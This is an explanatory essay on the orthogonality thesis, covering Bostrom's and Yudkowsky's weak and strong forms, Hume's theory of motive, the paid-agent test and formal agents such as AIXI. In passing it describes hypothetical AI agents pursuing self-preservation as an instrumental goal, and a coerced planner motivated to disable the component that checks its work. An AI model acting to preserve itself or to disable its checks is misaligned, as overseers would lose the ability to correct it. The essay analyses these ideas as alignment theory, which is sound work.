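# The Orthogonality Thesis in Its Weak and Strong Forms: Can a Highly Capable Agent Have Almost Any Terminal Goal?

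## What does the orthogonality thesis say, and what do its terms mean?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim, in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any ultimate goal. If the thesis is true, someone who knew only how intelligent a machine was could not infer its ultimate goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and standard wording in 2012. People use it mainly in arguments about AI risk, to counter the reassuring idea that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would also be intelligent enough to work out the right morality and follow it.

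Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known writers on AI risk, held that idea as a young man. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, on Read the Sequences, he recalls people telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, which he dismissed as denial. He reasoned that he had used his intelligence to build his own code of ethics, and that nobody can explain the Prisoner's Dilemma (a standard puzzle about cooperation) to a chimpanzee. He concluded that superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond the human level, "would necessarily imply supermorality". *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, a companion essay on the same site, explains that he had assumed, without noticing, that "should" was a sort of pure compellingness, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would be bound to do it.

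It is plausible, as Bostrom (2006) allowed in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking. But it is doubtful that thinking well about morality would make it want to act on its conclusions.

Ordinary people seem to take that step too. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) ran nine preregistered studies (with plans fixed in advance) on 3,895 participants, mostly British. In several, participants read about a sudden breakthrough that raised the intelligence of an AI called OmegaAI, or a man called Tom, from very low to superhuman. The story mentioned no change in values, yet participants rated the agent as more moral afterwards. They may only have expected, reasonably, that a more intelligent agent would know more about moral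 norms. The later studies therefore defined intelligence narrowly, as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent has, and asked separately about moral competence (understanding norms, predicting harm, explaining judgements) and moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, to help, to be fair). Participants expected both to rise, competence more than motivation. In one study the standardised effect on motivation was 1.07 for the AI and 0.56 for the man; researchers conventionally call 0.8 large.

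These ratings were of imaginary agents, and they did not consistently match how safe people felt. People trusted the more intelligent AI more, but saw it as more dangerous in some studies and less dangerous in others. The results are evidence that people readily infer good motives from intelligence, even when researchers define intelligence to exclude motives. Myers and Everett acknowledge that this does not bear on whether the thesis itself is true.

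### Bostrom's statement

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He means that an agent with "more or less any" final goal could "in principle" have more or less any level of intelligence.

"Orthogonal" means at right angles. The term suggests a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent and changing one coordinate does not require changing the other. The
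analogy is loose because goals have no natural order along a line. The thesis is about which agents could exist. It does not claim that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated in the agents people actually build, which is what "orthogonal" would mean in statistics.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, meaning skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, with no judgement of the ends themselves. Everyday usage is often broader. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014), John Danaher imagines a person whose great desire is to count all the blades of grass in the world. A philosopher might well call that person irrational, but an economist would not, because economists ask only whether someone's preferences are consistent and whether the person acts on them. Bostrom's usage is closer to the economist's, but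 it also requires an intelligent agent to be good at getting what it wants.

Bostrom takes his illustration from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who described a man with "Future-Tuesday-Indifference". The man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except for any that fall on a future Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because he uses "intelligence" to mean only the ability to forecast and plan, and the man could still do both impeccably.

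Bostrom defines intelligence as means-end skill because that skill matters most for predicting what a system will do. A reader may suspect that the thesis depends entirely on this definition, but Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article by Yudkowsky on a reference site, uses an engineering example to show why the skill matters whatever we call it. Suppose a machine can build Dyson spheres, vast structures for capturing a star's energy. It will keep building them even if a philosopher declines to call it intelligent because its aims are unreasonable.

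A "final goal", or *terminal goal*, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something it wants only because it serves a terminal goal. In David Hume's example, a merchant wants to know the sum total of his accounts with someone only to learn what amount will pay the debt. The thesis concerns only terminal goals. Instrumental goals do depend on intelligence, since a more intelligent agent sees more and better means. Bostrom also argues that agents with very different terminal goals would share many instrumental ones, such as staying in existence long enough to achieve their terminal goals. His deliberately odd examples of possible terminal goals are counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the decimal places of pi indefinitely, and maximising the number of paperclips.

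### The paperclip maximiser

The paperclip example has become the standard one, and it is easiest to state with a *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a score so that one can describe an agent as seeking high scores. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, gives this agent a score proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts. If all paperclips last equally long, the score amounts to a count. Because outcomes are uncertain, the agent weights each score by its probability and picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

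EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Here *o* stands for each possible outcome, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes action *a*, and U(*o*) is the outcome's score.

Suppose the machine is choosing between two plans. Plan A uses an existing press and yields 400,000 paperclips for certain. Plan B builds a new factory, with a 50% chance of 1,000,000 paperclips and a 50% chance of none, so its expected yield is 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000. The machine chooses B because its expected yield is higher.

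When the agent becomes more intelligent, it thinks of a plan C, which is to spend a year on metallurgy while producing nothing and then build a better factory. This plan has an 80% chance of producing 2,000,000 paperclips and otherwise produces none. Its expected score is 1,600,000, so the agent chooses it. The agent's behaviour has changed a good deal, because it is now doing science, but its utility function has not changed.

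The goal can also change while intelligence stays the same. Suppose the same budget could pay for plan D, a clinic that treats 3,000 patients and makes no paperclips. Under the original function, D scores zero. If the function counts patients treated instead, D scores 3,000 and the other three plans score zero, but all the forecasts about presses, factories and clinics stay the same.

The example shows how intelligence and goals could vary independently in a machine where one part forecasts outcomes and another scores them. Whether every capable mind could have that structure is a harder question, and several objections to the thesis start there.

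### "More or less" and "in principle"

The phrase "more or less" makes room for exceptions, which Bostrom lists:

- A very unintelligent system might be unable to hold a very complex goal, because complex goals take up memory.
- A goal may have to be integrated with the way the agent decides before the agent can count as having it, and that takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. A line about paperclips in a file that the machine never consults would not be a goal.
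- A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom calls these constraints weak. Cannon (2012) disagrees about at least two of them in *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?* Cannon argues that, for any given agent, innumerable goals are too complex to hold. Innumerable goals are also self-undermining, in Cannon's view, and an agent can undermine itself by changing its surroundings as well as by rewriting its own mind.

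Cannon is right about the number of excluded goals, but that number matters less than which goals are excluded and for which agents. The limit on complexity binds simple agents and loosens as intelligence rises, and arguments about risk concern highly capable agents. A self-undermining goal limits how long an agent with that goal could last, not whether it could exist. Neither constraint rules out a superintelligence that wants paperclips. Cannon's broader version does raise a question that Bostrom's short list leaves open, which is how many goals would undermine their holders once those holders could rewrite themselves or had to deal with rivals.

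"In principle" means that the combinations are logically possible. The claim covers the whole range of possible designs, though a particular design may well restrict which goals an agent can have. Arbital gives the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent whose design lets it care only about functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. Nobody could easily adapt it to want large diamonds in the world. This doesn't contradict the thesis, which requires only that some possible agent could want them. Arbital also distinguishes a weak form of the thesis, that such an agent is possible, from a strong form, that it need not be any more complicated or defective than other agents.

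### Hume on belief and motive

The idea that knowledge and motive are separate is much older than computers. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that reason does two things: it traces how ideas relate, as in mathematics, and it finds out what causes what. Neither moves anyone to act. If a person is indifferent to both a cause and its effect, learning that one produces the other will not move them. The impulse has to come from a "passion", Hume's word for desires and emotions alike, and reason then directs it. This is why he called reason "the slave of the passions" and held that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched is not going against reason. When people call a desire unreasonable, Hume thought, the fault really lies in a judgement about what exists or which means will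 work. Someone who longs for a fruit because they believe it is delicious stops longing for it when they learn that it is not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, scholars disagree over whether one of his main arguments is sound, and over whether he thought reason guides the choice of means or doubted that practical reason exists. On either reading, he denied that reason can evaluate ends.

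The young Yudkowsky argued that intelligence leads to true moral beliefs, and that those beliefs lead to good motives. If Hume was right, the second step fails. Bostrom welcomes this support for the orthogonality thesis but does not rely on it, since even if moral beliefs did motivate an agent, it might, for instance, have other desires strong enough to override them. Hume also explained why the second step seems sound. Some passions, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. On that account, when a thoughtful person acts out of kindness, an onlooker can easily attribute the act to the person's reasoning.

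### What the thesis leaves open

The thesis is about which agents are possible, and it does not imply that bad goals are likely. The possible agents include kind ones as well as paperclip maximisers. It contradicts what Arbital calls "inevitablist" views, for example that any AI will end up pursuing only its own survival, or that an AI built to make paperclips would reflect, find the goal stupid and come to value all sapient life instead. Myers and Everett point out that intelligence and good conduct could still go together in practice. They cite evidence that the more capable of today's deployed models tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, and they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. Predicting what goals AI systems will have requires further premises about how people train them and what happens to their goals afterwards.

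The thesis also doesn't imply that a developer could easily install a chosen goal. Bostrom says in a footnote that this might be hard in practice even for someone who already knew how to build the intelligence. He believes a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build in than human-like values, but that is a separate claim about engineering, which could be false even if the thesis is true. He also denies that the thesis makes superintelligent agents unpredictable. An observer might be able to predict a machine's behavior from knowing what goal its competent designers intended to give it, or from knowing that it was a copy of a human brain and had probably inherited human motives.

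The thesis is about which agents can exist, so it does not imply that all moralities are equally sound. A person can believe that cruelty is objectively wrong and still accept that someone could build a machine indifferent to it. On Arbital's account, a paperclip maximiser would be working out which actions lead to more paperclips, a factual question that it might answer perfectly well, so it would not be disagreeing with anyone about ethics. The moral theory that does conflict with the thesis, according to Arbital, is *universalist moral internalism*, the view that knowing what is right must motivate any mind that knows it. Bostrom thinks the thesis could hold even if that view is correct, because a mind might be extremely good at planning and still lack what it needs to understand moral facts fully.

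## What separates the weak form from the strong form?

The weak form of the thesis says only that an agent with a given goal is possible. In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky writes that because making paperclips is a tractable goal, "somewhere in the design space is an agent that optimizes that goal". A goal is tractable if it is feasible to compute which actions would achieve it, and the design space is the set of all possible minds. Yudkowsky's strong form adds that "the agent is as tractable as the goal", meaning that it doesn't have to be "twisted or complicated or inefficient", or have odd defects in how it reflects on itself.

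Suppose engineers could build a superintelligent paperclip maximiser only by adding a large and delicate mechanism that stopped it from ever questioning its goal. The weak form would be true because the machine could exist, but the strong form would be false because a machine with some other goal would not need the mechanism.

Yudkowsky also mentions an "ultraweak" version without defining it, though its meaning is clear enough from the context. He imagines a sceptic who finds wanting paperclips as strange as believing that 2 + 2 = 5. The sceptic might grant that, among so many possible minds, some hold that belief, but still expect those minds to be feeble, defective, hard to specify or unlikely ever to occur. The ultraweak version is the equivalent claim about goals, that some possible mind wants paperclips, though it may not be an intelligent one. A sceptic who accepts this has conceded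 very little, since the weak form requires a mind as intelligent as you like.

### The paid-agent test

Yudkowsky makes the strong form testable by comparing an agent that wants paperclips with one that makes them for pay. Suppose powerful aliens credibly offered humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special intellectual difficulty responding. They would need to estimate how many paperclips each plan would yield and search for a plan with a high yield. They would still remember to harvest and eat food, and they could take any other actions that would lead to more paperclips later.

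The strong form is then the claim that however well you, or a superintelligent version of you, could bring about an outcome for a huge payment, an agent that wants the outcome for its own sake can do at least as well. If U is a utility function, and both agents have the same resources, this comes to:

Want(U) ≥ Paid(U), for every U the thesis covers

Here Paid(U) is the best score that an agent working for pay could reach, and Want(U) is the best score that an agent with U as its terminal goal could reach. Because the claim compares the best agent of each kind, a badly designed paperclip maximiser that performs poorly is not a counterexample. But the claim covers every U, so a single goal for which Want(U) is lower than Paid(U) would refute it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who commented on the Arbital article, thought the thesis was much more likely to fail for human values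 than for paperclips, and noted that most plausible failures would be bad news.

Yudkowsky gives an example of how the strong form could fail. An agent might keep wanting paperclips only if some defect hid from it how pointless they are, and that defect might also limit its intelligence. A superintelligence paid to make paperclips would not need the defect, since it could admit that they are pointless and make them anyway, so it could become far more capable.

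If the aliens in this test pay promptly, the paid agent can spend its earnings on more factories, which gives it an advantage unrelated to its motives. Jessica Taylor, who has written a detailed critique of the strong form, suggests imagining that the payment comes in the far future, perhaps even in another universe. Taylor argues that a belief about such a distant reward works more like a terminal goal. The change also removes the paid agent's extra income.

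In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong describes how an agent could satisfy the weak form without settling the strong one. He starts from the fact that someone with a gun to their head will work hard at almost any task, though the gun doesn't change how intelligent they are. He then combines the gunman and the victim in one machine. One part measures progress towards some goal, such as making paperclips, and punishes or erases the other part if progress is poor. This part need not be intelligent, because it only has to check results. The other part is a capable planner that cares above all about its own survival.

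Counted as one agent, the whole machine is capable and pursues paperclips, which is what the weak form requires, at least for goals whose progress a machine can measure. But it is a rather twisted agent, because it has a part that measures progress and coerces the planner. A willing paperclip maker would not need that part, and the planner would presumably have a motive to disable it if it could. The strong form requires that a simpler agent, without the coercive part, could do at least as well. Armstrong suggests that we could get such an agent if the planner were anything like a human, because it would soon absorb the imposed goal into its own motivation and the coercive part could then be removed.

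### How much lost efficiency would refute it?

Read strictly, "at least as well" allows no loss. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky proposed a looser standard, counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equivalent resources, and about equal to it in technology. Christiano had assumed that the paperclip maximiser's relative efficiency must approach 100% as the agents become more sophisticated, so a permanent 5% loss would refute the thesis.

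Christiano thought a loss of that size would be regrettable but far from catastrophic, and offered a toy model in which two projects race and the more productive one takes over the world. Productivity varies randomly, typically by a factor of two either way, so a project with a 5% handicap still wins about 48% of the time. The handicap would matter more if there were more competitors or the race were long enough for luck to average out. So someone could reject the strong form by Christiano's standard and still expect agents with odd goals to be formidable.

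Efficiency also affects what the weak form means. Christiano asked whether an "arbitrarily powerful" agent could be a crude search running on an enormous amount of computing power. If so, the weak form is easy to satisfy but of little use for forecasting, because any physical machine has limited resources. He thought the only robust argument for the thesis was that agents with unlimited computing power can probably have any goal, and pointed out that this leaves open whether efficient agents can too.

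### What "tractability" covers

A defender could make the strong form true by definition, by counting any difficulty the agent faces as part of the difficulty of its goal. Suppose an agent needs 100 hours of computing to plan its paperclip production, and another 900 hours to make sure it will still want paperclips after its next upgrade. The defender could say that this goal takes 1,000 hours to pursue, so the agent is still exactly as tractable as its goal.

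Yudkowsky rules this out by defining a goal's tractability to cover only the search for outward actions that achieve outward results. In this example, that search takes 100 hours. The definition excludes questions such as how the agent can make sure it goes on pursuing U and what kind of successor would want U. If those questions turned out to be especially hard for every goal except being nice to all sapient life, the difficulty would count against the thesis. He wants the thesis to be a falsifiable claim about how minds work.

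However, the paid agent also has a terminal goal, whatever it wants the money for, and must keep that goal through its upgrades. If doing so takes every agent 900 hours regardless of its goal, neither the paid agent nor the willing one gains an advantage over the other. The strong form fails only if a desire for paperclips is harder to keep than the goals that agents could have instead.

Tractability includes the difficulty of understanding the goal. *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that an agent can only have goals that fit into its model of the world. A worm with 302 neurons has no concept of a job, so it can't want one. More intelligence does not fully remove the problem, since an agent is always smaller than its world and some concepts will be too large for it. A commenter replied that this complexity can fairly count as part of a goal's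 tractability. The paid-agent test supports the reply, because nobody could pay the worm to get a job either. This limit restricts which goals the strong form covers, but it affects the paid agent and the willing agent equally.

Armstrong argues that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal of feasible complexity that does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. Like Bostrom's exceptions, this excludes hugely complex goals and the wish to be stupid. It also excludes a goal that refers to intelligence through mathematics, namely proving a statement constructed so that a more intelligent version of the agent could not prove it. He limits the claim to highly intelligent agents because one can always make an agent less intelligent, so only high levels of intelligence are in dispute.

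Another commenter on the Arbital article complained that defenders had also excluded circular preferences, as when an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The commenter argued that if defenders keep excluding every goal that powerful agents turn out to be unable to have, the thesis becomes a tautology. The reply was that the arguments that use the thesis would still work if it covered only non-circular preferences. That is true, but the complaint is a good reason to fix the exclusions in advance. The paid-agent test covers most of them, since it lets a defender exclude a goal that a paid agent couldn't pursue either.

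### Four goals

Yudkowsky's example of making paperclips is an easy case because the goal is tractable. The weak form implies that a highly intelligent agent with that goal is possible, and the strong form implies that it could make paperclips as well as an agent paid to do so.

The goal of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd is impossible to achieve, whatever an agent is paid. The weak form covers only achievable goals, so it doesn't apply. The strong form still holds, since the paid agent scores zero and the willing agent can't do worse. Every action gets the same score under this goal, so an agent with no other goal would have no reason to prefer one action to another.

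His third example involves SHA-512, a standard procedure that turns any piece of data into a string of 512 bits, with the slightest change to the data scrambling the result. The goal is for this procedure to give zero as often as possible when applied to a digital description of the quantum state of the whole universe. Unlike the apples, this is not self-contradictory, and the universe might pass through such a state. But nobody could obtain the description, and even with it, a given state has only about one chance in 2⁵¹² of giving zero. Paying people wouldn't help them find a plan. So the weak form does not imply that an agent could be good at this, and according to the strong form, an agent that wanted it would be as helpless as one working for pay. A mind with this goal might still exist and be clever in other ways, but its existence would not test the thesis.

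The fourth goal is to make paperclips for some terminal reason other than valuing paperclips. Making the paperclips is no harder than before, but the goal also specifies the agent's motive. Two agents could make identical heaps of paperclips, one because it values paperclips and the other for a different reason, and a utility function that scores only the heaps would rate them equally. Yudkowsky accepts goals of this kind as exceptions to both forms. The thesis covers goals that specify results, however strange, and leaves open how the agent reaches them.

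### Measuring complication by length of code

Yudkowsky does not say how to measure whether an agent is "complicated". Taylor's interpretation is that, for a given level of intelligence and a given goal, the strong form implies roughly:

length(agent) ≈ length(intelligence) + length(goal) + constant

Each length is the amount of code needed to specify that item, and the constant covers the code that joins the two parts. Suppose a certain level of intelligence takes 1,000,000 bits to specify, the paperclip goal takes 5,000 and the joining code takes 1,000. The whole agent should then take about 1,006,000 bits. If the shortest working version took 1,206,000 bits, because it needed 200,000 bits of extra code to keep it from abandoning the paperclip goal, the weak form would still hold but the strong form would be false.

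The formula makes the claim more definite by measuring the size of any failure, whether the agent takes more bits than predicted or fewer. Suppose a goal of caring for people takes 50,000 bits by itself, but 40,000 of those describe concepts that the intelligent part already contains. The agent would then take about 1,011,000 bits, where the formula predicts 1,051,000. Yudkowsky's wording rules out extra difficulty but doesn't obviously rule out this kind of overlap. Taylor does count such overlap against the strong form, because it would make some combinations of intelligence and goal more natural than others.

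Code length also affects probability. In a standard scheme due to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, each additional bit halves the weight given to a program, so a program ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. The strong form therefore does not make all goals equally likely. Even if the formula held exactly, agents with short goals would be far more probable under this scheme than equally intelligent agents with long ones. Real training is not a random draw of programs, so we can infer little from this about which goals AI systems will have.

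The formula leaves out speed. A very short program can take longer than the age of the universe to choose an action, so an agent could satisfy the formula and still have the kind of inefficiency that Yudkowsky's strong form rules out. It is best to treat Taylor's version as an account of "complicated" and to keep the paid-agent test for the rest.

### Other claims called "strong"

Other writers use "strong" for different claims. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguish the two forms by the role of the agent's environment. Their strong thesis is that in any given environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. Their weak thesis is that for more or less any combination of intelligence level and final goal, there is some environment in which the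 two are compatible.

They consider three kinds of environment. They accept the thesis in full where the AI is by far the most powerful agent and need not worry about how others treat it. Where a few other agents are powerful enough to matter, the AI will probably modify its goal somewhat to get better treatment from them. Where the AI competes with many equals and barely survives, it gives up nearly all of its original goal. They acknowledge that the last two cases count against their strong thesis but do not refute their weak one.

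Miller and colleagues' distinction is different from Yudkowsky's. If wanting paperclips always required a crippling defect, Yudkowsky's strong form would be false. But an AI with no rivals could have the defect and keep its goal, so its case would not contradict Miller and colleagues' strong thesis. If competition instead forced every agent to give up its original goal, their strong thesis would be false. Yudkowsky's might survive, since an agent that started out wanting paperclips would be no worse off than one with any other starting goal. The exception would be if some agents already had the goal that competition favours and so had nothing to give up.

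*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 LessWrong post by lumpenspace, distinguishes two claims. "Logical orthogonality" is the claim that a brilliant paperclip maximiser exists somewhere among all possible minds. "Empirical orthogonality" is the claim that arbitrary goals remain a plausible result of realistic training, selection, self-modification and competition. lumpenspace fully accepts the first claim but rejects the second, which is the "strong orthogonality" of the title.

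Yudkowsky's strong form lies between these claims. It requires that the agent be possible and also free of special handicaps, but it doesn't cover what any training process would produce. Engineers with a deep understanding of minds might be able to build an efficient paperclip maximiser even if no existing training method would ever lead to one. Evidence about what training produces therefore can't refute the strong form directly. Such evidence is relevant only if it shows that some goals inherently handicap the agents that have them, which lumpenspace also argues.

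Some people take the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals are statistically independent, so that knowing how intelligent an agent is tells you almost nothing about what it wants. This claim goes well beyond even Yudkowsky's strong form. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports two polls on how people interpret the thesis. In one, 14 of 16 respondents took it to imply no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options about what is theoretically possible. The samples are tiny, and some people may have read "no relationship" as "no logical implication", so the polls show only that readers don't all interpret the thesis the same way.

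*Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes orthogonality "in design", where builders could construct a system for any goal, from orthogonality "at runtime", where a single system can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. Neither of Yudkowsky's forms requires switching, so a machine whose goal could never be anything but paperclips would be an example for both.

### Rival claims

The most direct rival to the weak form is inevitability, the claim that every sufficiently capable agent will end up with one particular goal. Yudkowsky judges capability by what an agent can do, as in the Dyson sphere example. He also describes a milder version, *pragmatic inevitability*, which claims that almost all the methods of AI development that humans could feasibly use lead to agents that behave as if they were pursuing one particular goal, perhaps among others. This is compatible with the weak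 form and even the strong one, because the agents that lack this goal might all have designs that humans could never reach. It conflicts with *implementation dependence*, Yudkowsky's name for the claim that feasible methods are varied enough to produce both AI that shares human values and AI that does not.

Armstrong distinguishes two claims that oppose the thesis and also concern what humans could build. *Incompleteness* is the claim that some goals are impossible for any superintelligence designed by humans. *Convergence* is the much bolder claim that all such superintelligences would have one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness is enough to contradict the version of the thesis about what humans could build, but people who reject the thesis often have convergence in mind.

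The diagonality thesis holds that terminal goals converge to a single point as intelligence grows. The name refers to a graph of intelligence and goals, on which possible agents would lie along a diagonal line instead of filling the whole area if goals depended on intelligence. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Land, though the wording is Taylor's. In Land's version, as lumpenspace explains it, agents converge on the pursuit of more intelligence, which doesn't imply that they become kind. Diagonality is a claim about a trend, so it could be true even if there were a few rare exceptions, whereas a single exception would refute inevitability.

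Taylor rejects both diagonality and the strong form, and argues instead for the obliqueness thesis, that growing intelligence changes an agent's values without making all agents' values converge. Taylor's reason is that minds do not divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which stay fixed. If obliqueness is true, very intelligent agents may still want very different things, so the thesis gives no assurance that they will be friendly to humans.

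| Claim | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Ultraweak form | Some possible mind, perhaps a feeble one, has the goal | A coherent goal that no mind of any kind could have |
| Weak form | For any achievable goal, an arbitrarily intelligent agent that pursues it is possible | An achievable goal that no highly intelligent agent could pursue |
| Strong form | Such an agent needs no extra complication, inefficiency or defect | A goal that agents could pursue better for pay than for its own sake, or that is especially hard to keep |
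| Strong form in code length | An agent's code is about as long as its intelligence plus its goal plus a constant | A combination whose shortest code is much longer or shorter than that |
| Compatibility in any environment | More or less any intelligence and goal can go together in every environment | An environment in which intelligent agents would give up a wide range of goals |
| Empirical orthogonality | Realistic training, self-modification and competition leave arbitrary goals a likely outcome | Evidence that these processes reliably steer capable systems away from arbitrary goals |
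| Statistical independence | Knowing an agent's intelligence tells you almost nothing about its goals | A substantial correlation between intelligence and goals |
| Inevitability | Every sufficiently capable agent ends up with a particular goal | One such agent that lastingly pursues something else |
| Pragmatic inevitability | Almost all feasible development methods lead to a particular goal | A wide range of feasible methods that lead to agents without that goal |
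| Incompleteness | Some goals are out of reach for any superintelligence that humans could design | A method that could give such a superintelligence any goal |
| Convergence | All superintelligences of human design would have one of a small set of goals | Such superintelligences with a wide variety of goals |
| Diagonality thesis | Terminal goals converge to a single point as intelligence grows | Agents whose goals stay far apart however intelligent they become |
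| Obliqueness thesis | Growing intelligence changes values without making them all converge | Full convergence, or values that generally stay fixed as intelligence grows |

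## Why think an intelligent agent with an arbitrary goal is possible at all?

A single example of an intelligent agent with a given goal would be enough to prove the weak form for that goal. Nobody can yet point to a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, so people who accept the weak form have to argue for it. Their weakest argument is that there are a great many possible minds.

### The number of possible minds

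Bostrom asks us to imagine a space of all possible minds, in which human minds form one small, tight cluster. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill would be close neighbours in this space, however different they seem to us, because their brains were nearly identical in structure. Our sense of what any mind would naturally want comes from inside this cluster. Bostrom takes an example from Yudkowsky, who points to old science-fiction magazine covers that showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, as if a giant insect would be attracted to the same things as the artist. An alien might well care about food or injury because it would have evolved, but an artificial mind need not care about either.

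Arbital argues for this by counting possible minds. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible specifications, a number with 301,030 digits. A single mind that wanted paperclips would disprove the claim that no mind does, so that claim has 2^1,000,000 chances to be false. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* uses a billion binary design choices instead, and *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, uses a trillion bits. The exact size hardly matters. Even if only one specification in 10^300,000 produced a mind that wanted paperclips, the million-bit space would contain about 10^1,030 of them.

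But the fraction could be zero. A commenter on the Arbital article compared the argument to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many whole numbers. There are infinitely many, but a theorem proves that none of them does. Someone who thinks that intelligence excludes wanting paperclips believes in something like a theorem about minds, and counting minds can't refute that belief.

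The count also includes stupid minds, so Yudkowsky accepts that someone who doubts the thesis can take it as support for the ultraweak form at best. He still finds it useful against the habit of asking what "AI" will want, as if all AIs would want the same things.

### Planning as a factual matter

Hume complained that writers on morality go from describing how things are to saying how they ought to be without explaining the step. He thought no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. Arbital bases an argument on a more modest claim, that we can answer many factual questions without deciding what is good. We can find out whether it is sunny without deciding whether we ought to go outside. How many paperclips a plan would produce is also a factual question, and so is which plan would produce the most.

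A machine that answers those two questions and then carries out the plan predicted to produce the most paperclips is a paperclip maximiser. Answering them doesn't require judging whether paperclips are worth having, so lacking human values need not make the machine's forecasts worse. Similarly, a doctor and a poisoner can use the same toxicology textbook to work out a dose correctly, even though their goals differ.

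This argument has a gap. A real machine can't think about everything, so it has to choose which experiments to run and which questions to spend computing time on, and that looks like a judgement about what matters. Yudkowsky answers that the goal itself can guide these choices. An hour of studying metallurgy is worthwhile if it will lead to more paperclips than any other use of the hour, and whether it will is again a factual question.

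*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that an absolute separation between intelligence and values is unrealistic. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is plausible for animals, but a paperclip maximiser's learning would also depend on its values, since it would study whatever helped it make paperclips. The objection gives a reason to doubt that such agents are likely, but the weak form claims only that they are possible.

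The argument assumes that a component for answering factual questions could be combined with one that chooses by any standard at all. One way to support this assumption is to specify such an agent.

### An agent with a blank for its goal

Let a *policy* be a complete rule for what to do in every situation. The agent gives each policy π a value and follows the policy with the highest:

Value(π) = Σ w(*h*) × Σ P(*x* | *h*, π) × U(*x*)

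Here *h* is a hypothesis about the world, and the first sum runs over every world that a computer program could simulate. The weight w(*h*) measures how seriously the agent takes that hypothesis. The second sum runs over every possible course of events *x*, and P(*x* | *h*, π) is the probability of *x* if the hypothesis is true and the agent follows π. U(*x*) is the score that the agent's utility function gives *x*.

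The weights come from Solomonoff's scheme, in which each extra bit of program length halves the weight. The agent learns by dropping hypotheses that conflict with what it observes. Suppose that only two are left, one with a program of 3 bits and the other with a program of 5 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which become 0.8 and 0.2 when rescaled to add up to 1. The agent has two policies to choose from:

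| What U counts | Policy | Result if the short hypothesis is true (0.8) | Result if the long hypothesis is true (0.2) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 1 | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Paperclips | 2 | 40 | 300 | 92 |
| Trees | 1 | 50 | 20 | 44 |
| Trees | 2 | 10 | 30 | 14 |

If U counts paperclips, the agent follows policy 2, and if U counts trees, it follows policy 1. The weights and forecasts are the same in both cases. If a new observation ruled out the short hypothesis, policy 2 would become better for trees as well, by 30 to 20, so the agent that counts trees would switch to policy 2 while keeping the same goal.

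Neither w nor P depends on U, so we can replace U with a different utility function and get an agent that reasons just as well in pursuit of a different goal. Yudkowsky concludes that any claim about what all possible minds must want is false for agents of this kind.

### AIXI and its reward

The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes it in one line, which in slightly simplified notation is:

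aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(*q*) 2^(−length of *q*)

The agent and its environment take turns for *m* rounds. In round *k* the agent takes an action aₖ, and the environment sends back an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward rₖ. In chess the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise.

The last sum covers every program *q* that would respond to the agent's actions with exactly those observations and rewards, and shorter programs get more weight. The alternating "max" and Σ signs describe planning. The agent considers an action, averages over the observations and rewards that might follow, considers its best next action in each case, and so on to the final round. "Arg max" means it takes the action with the highest resulting value.

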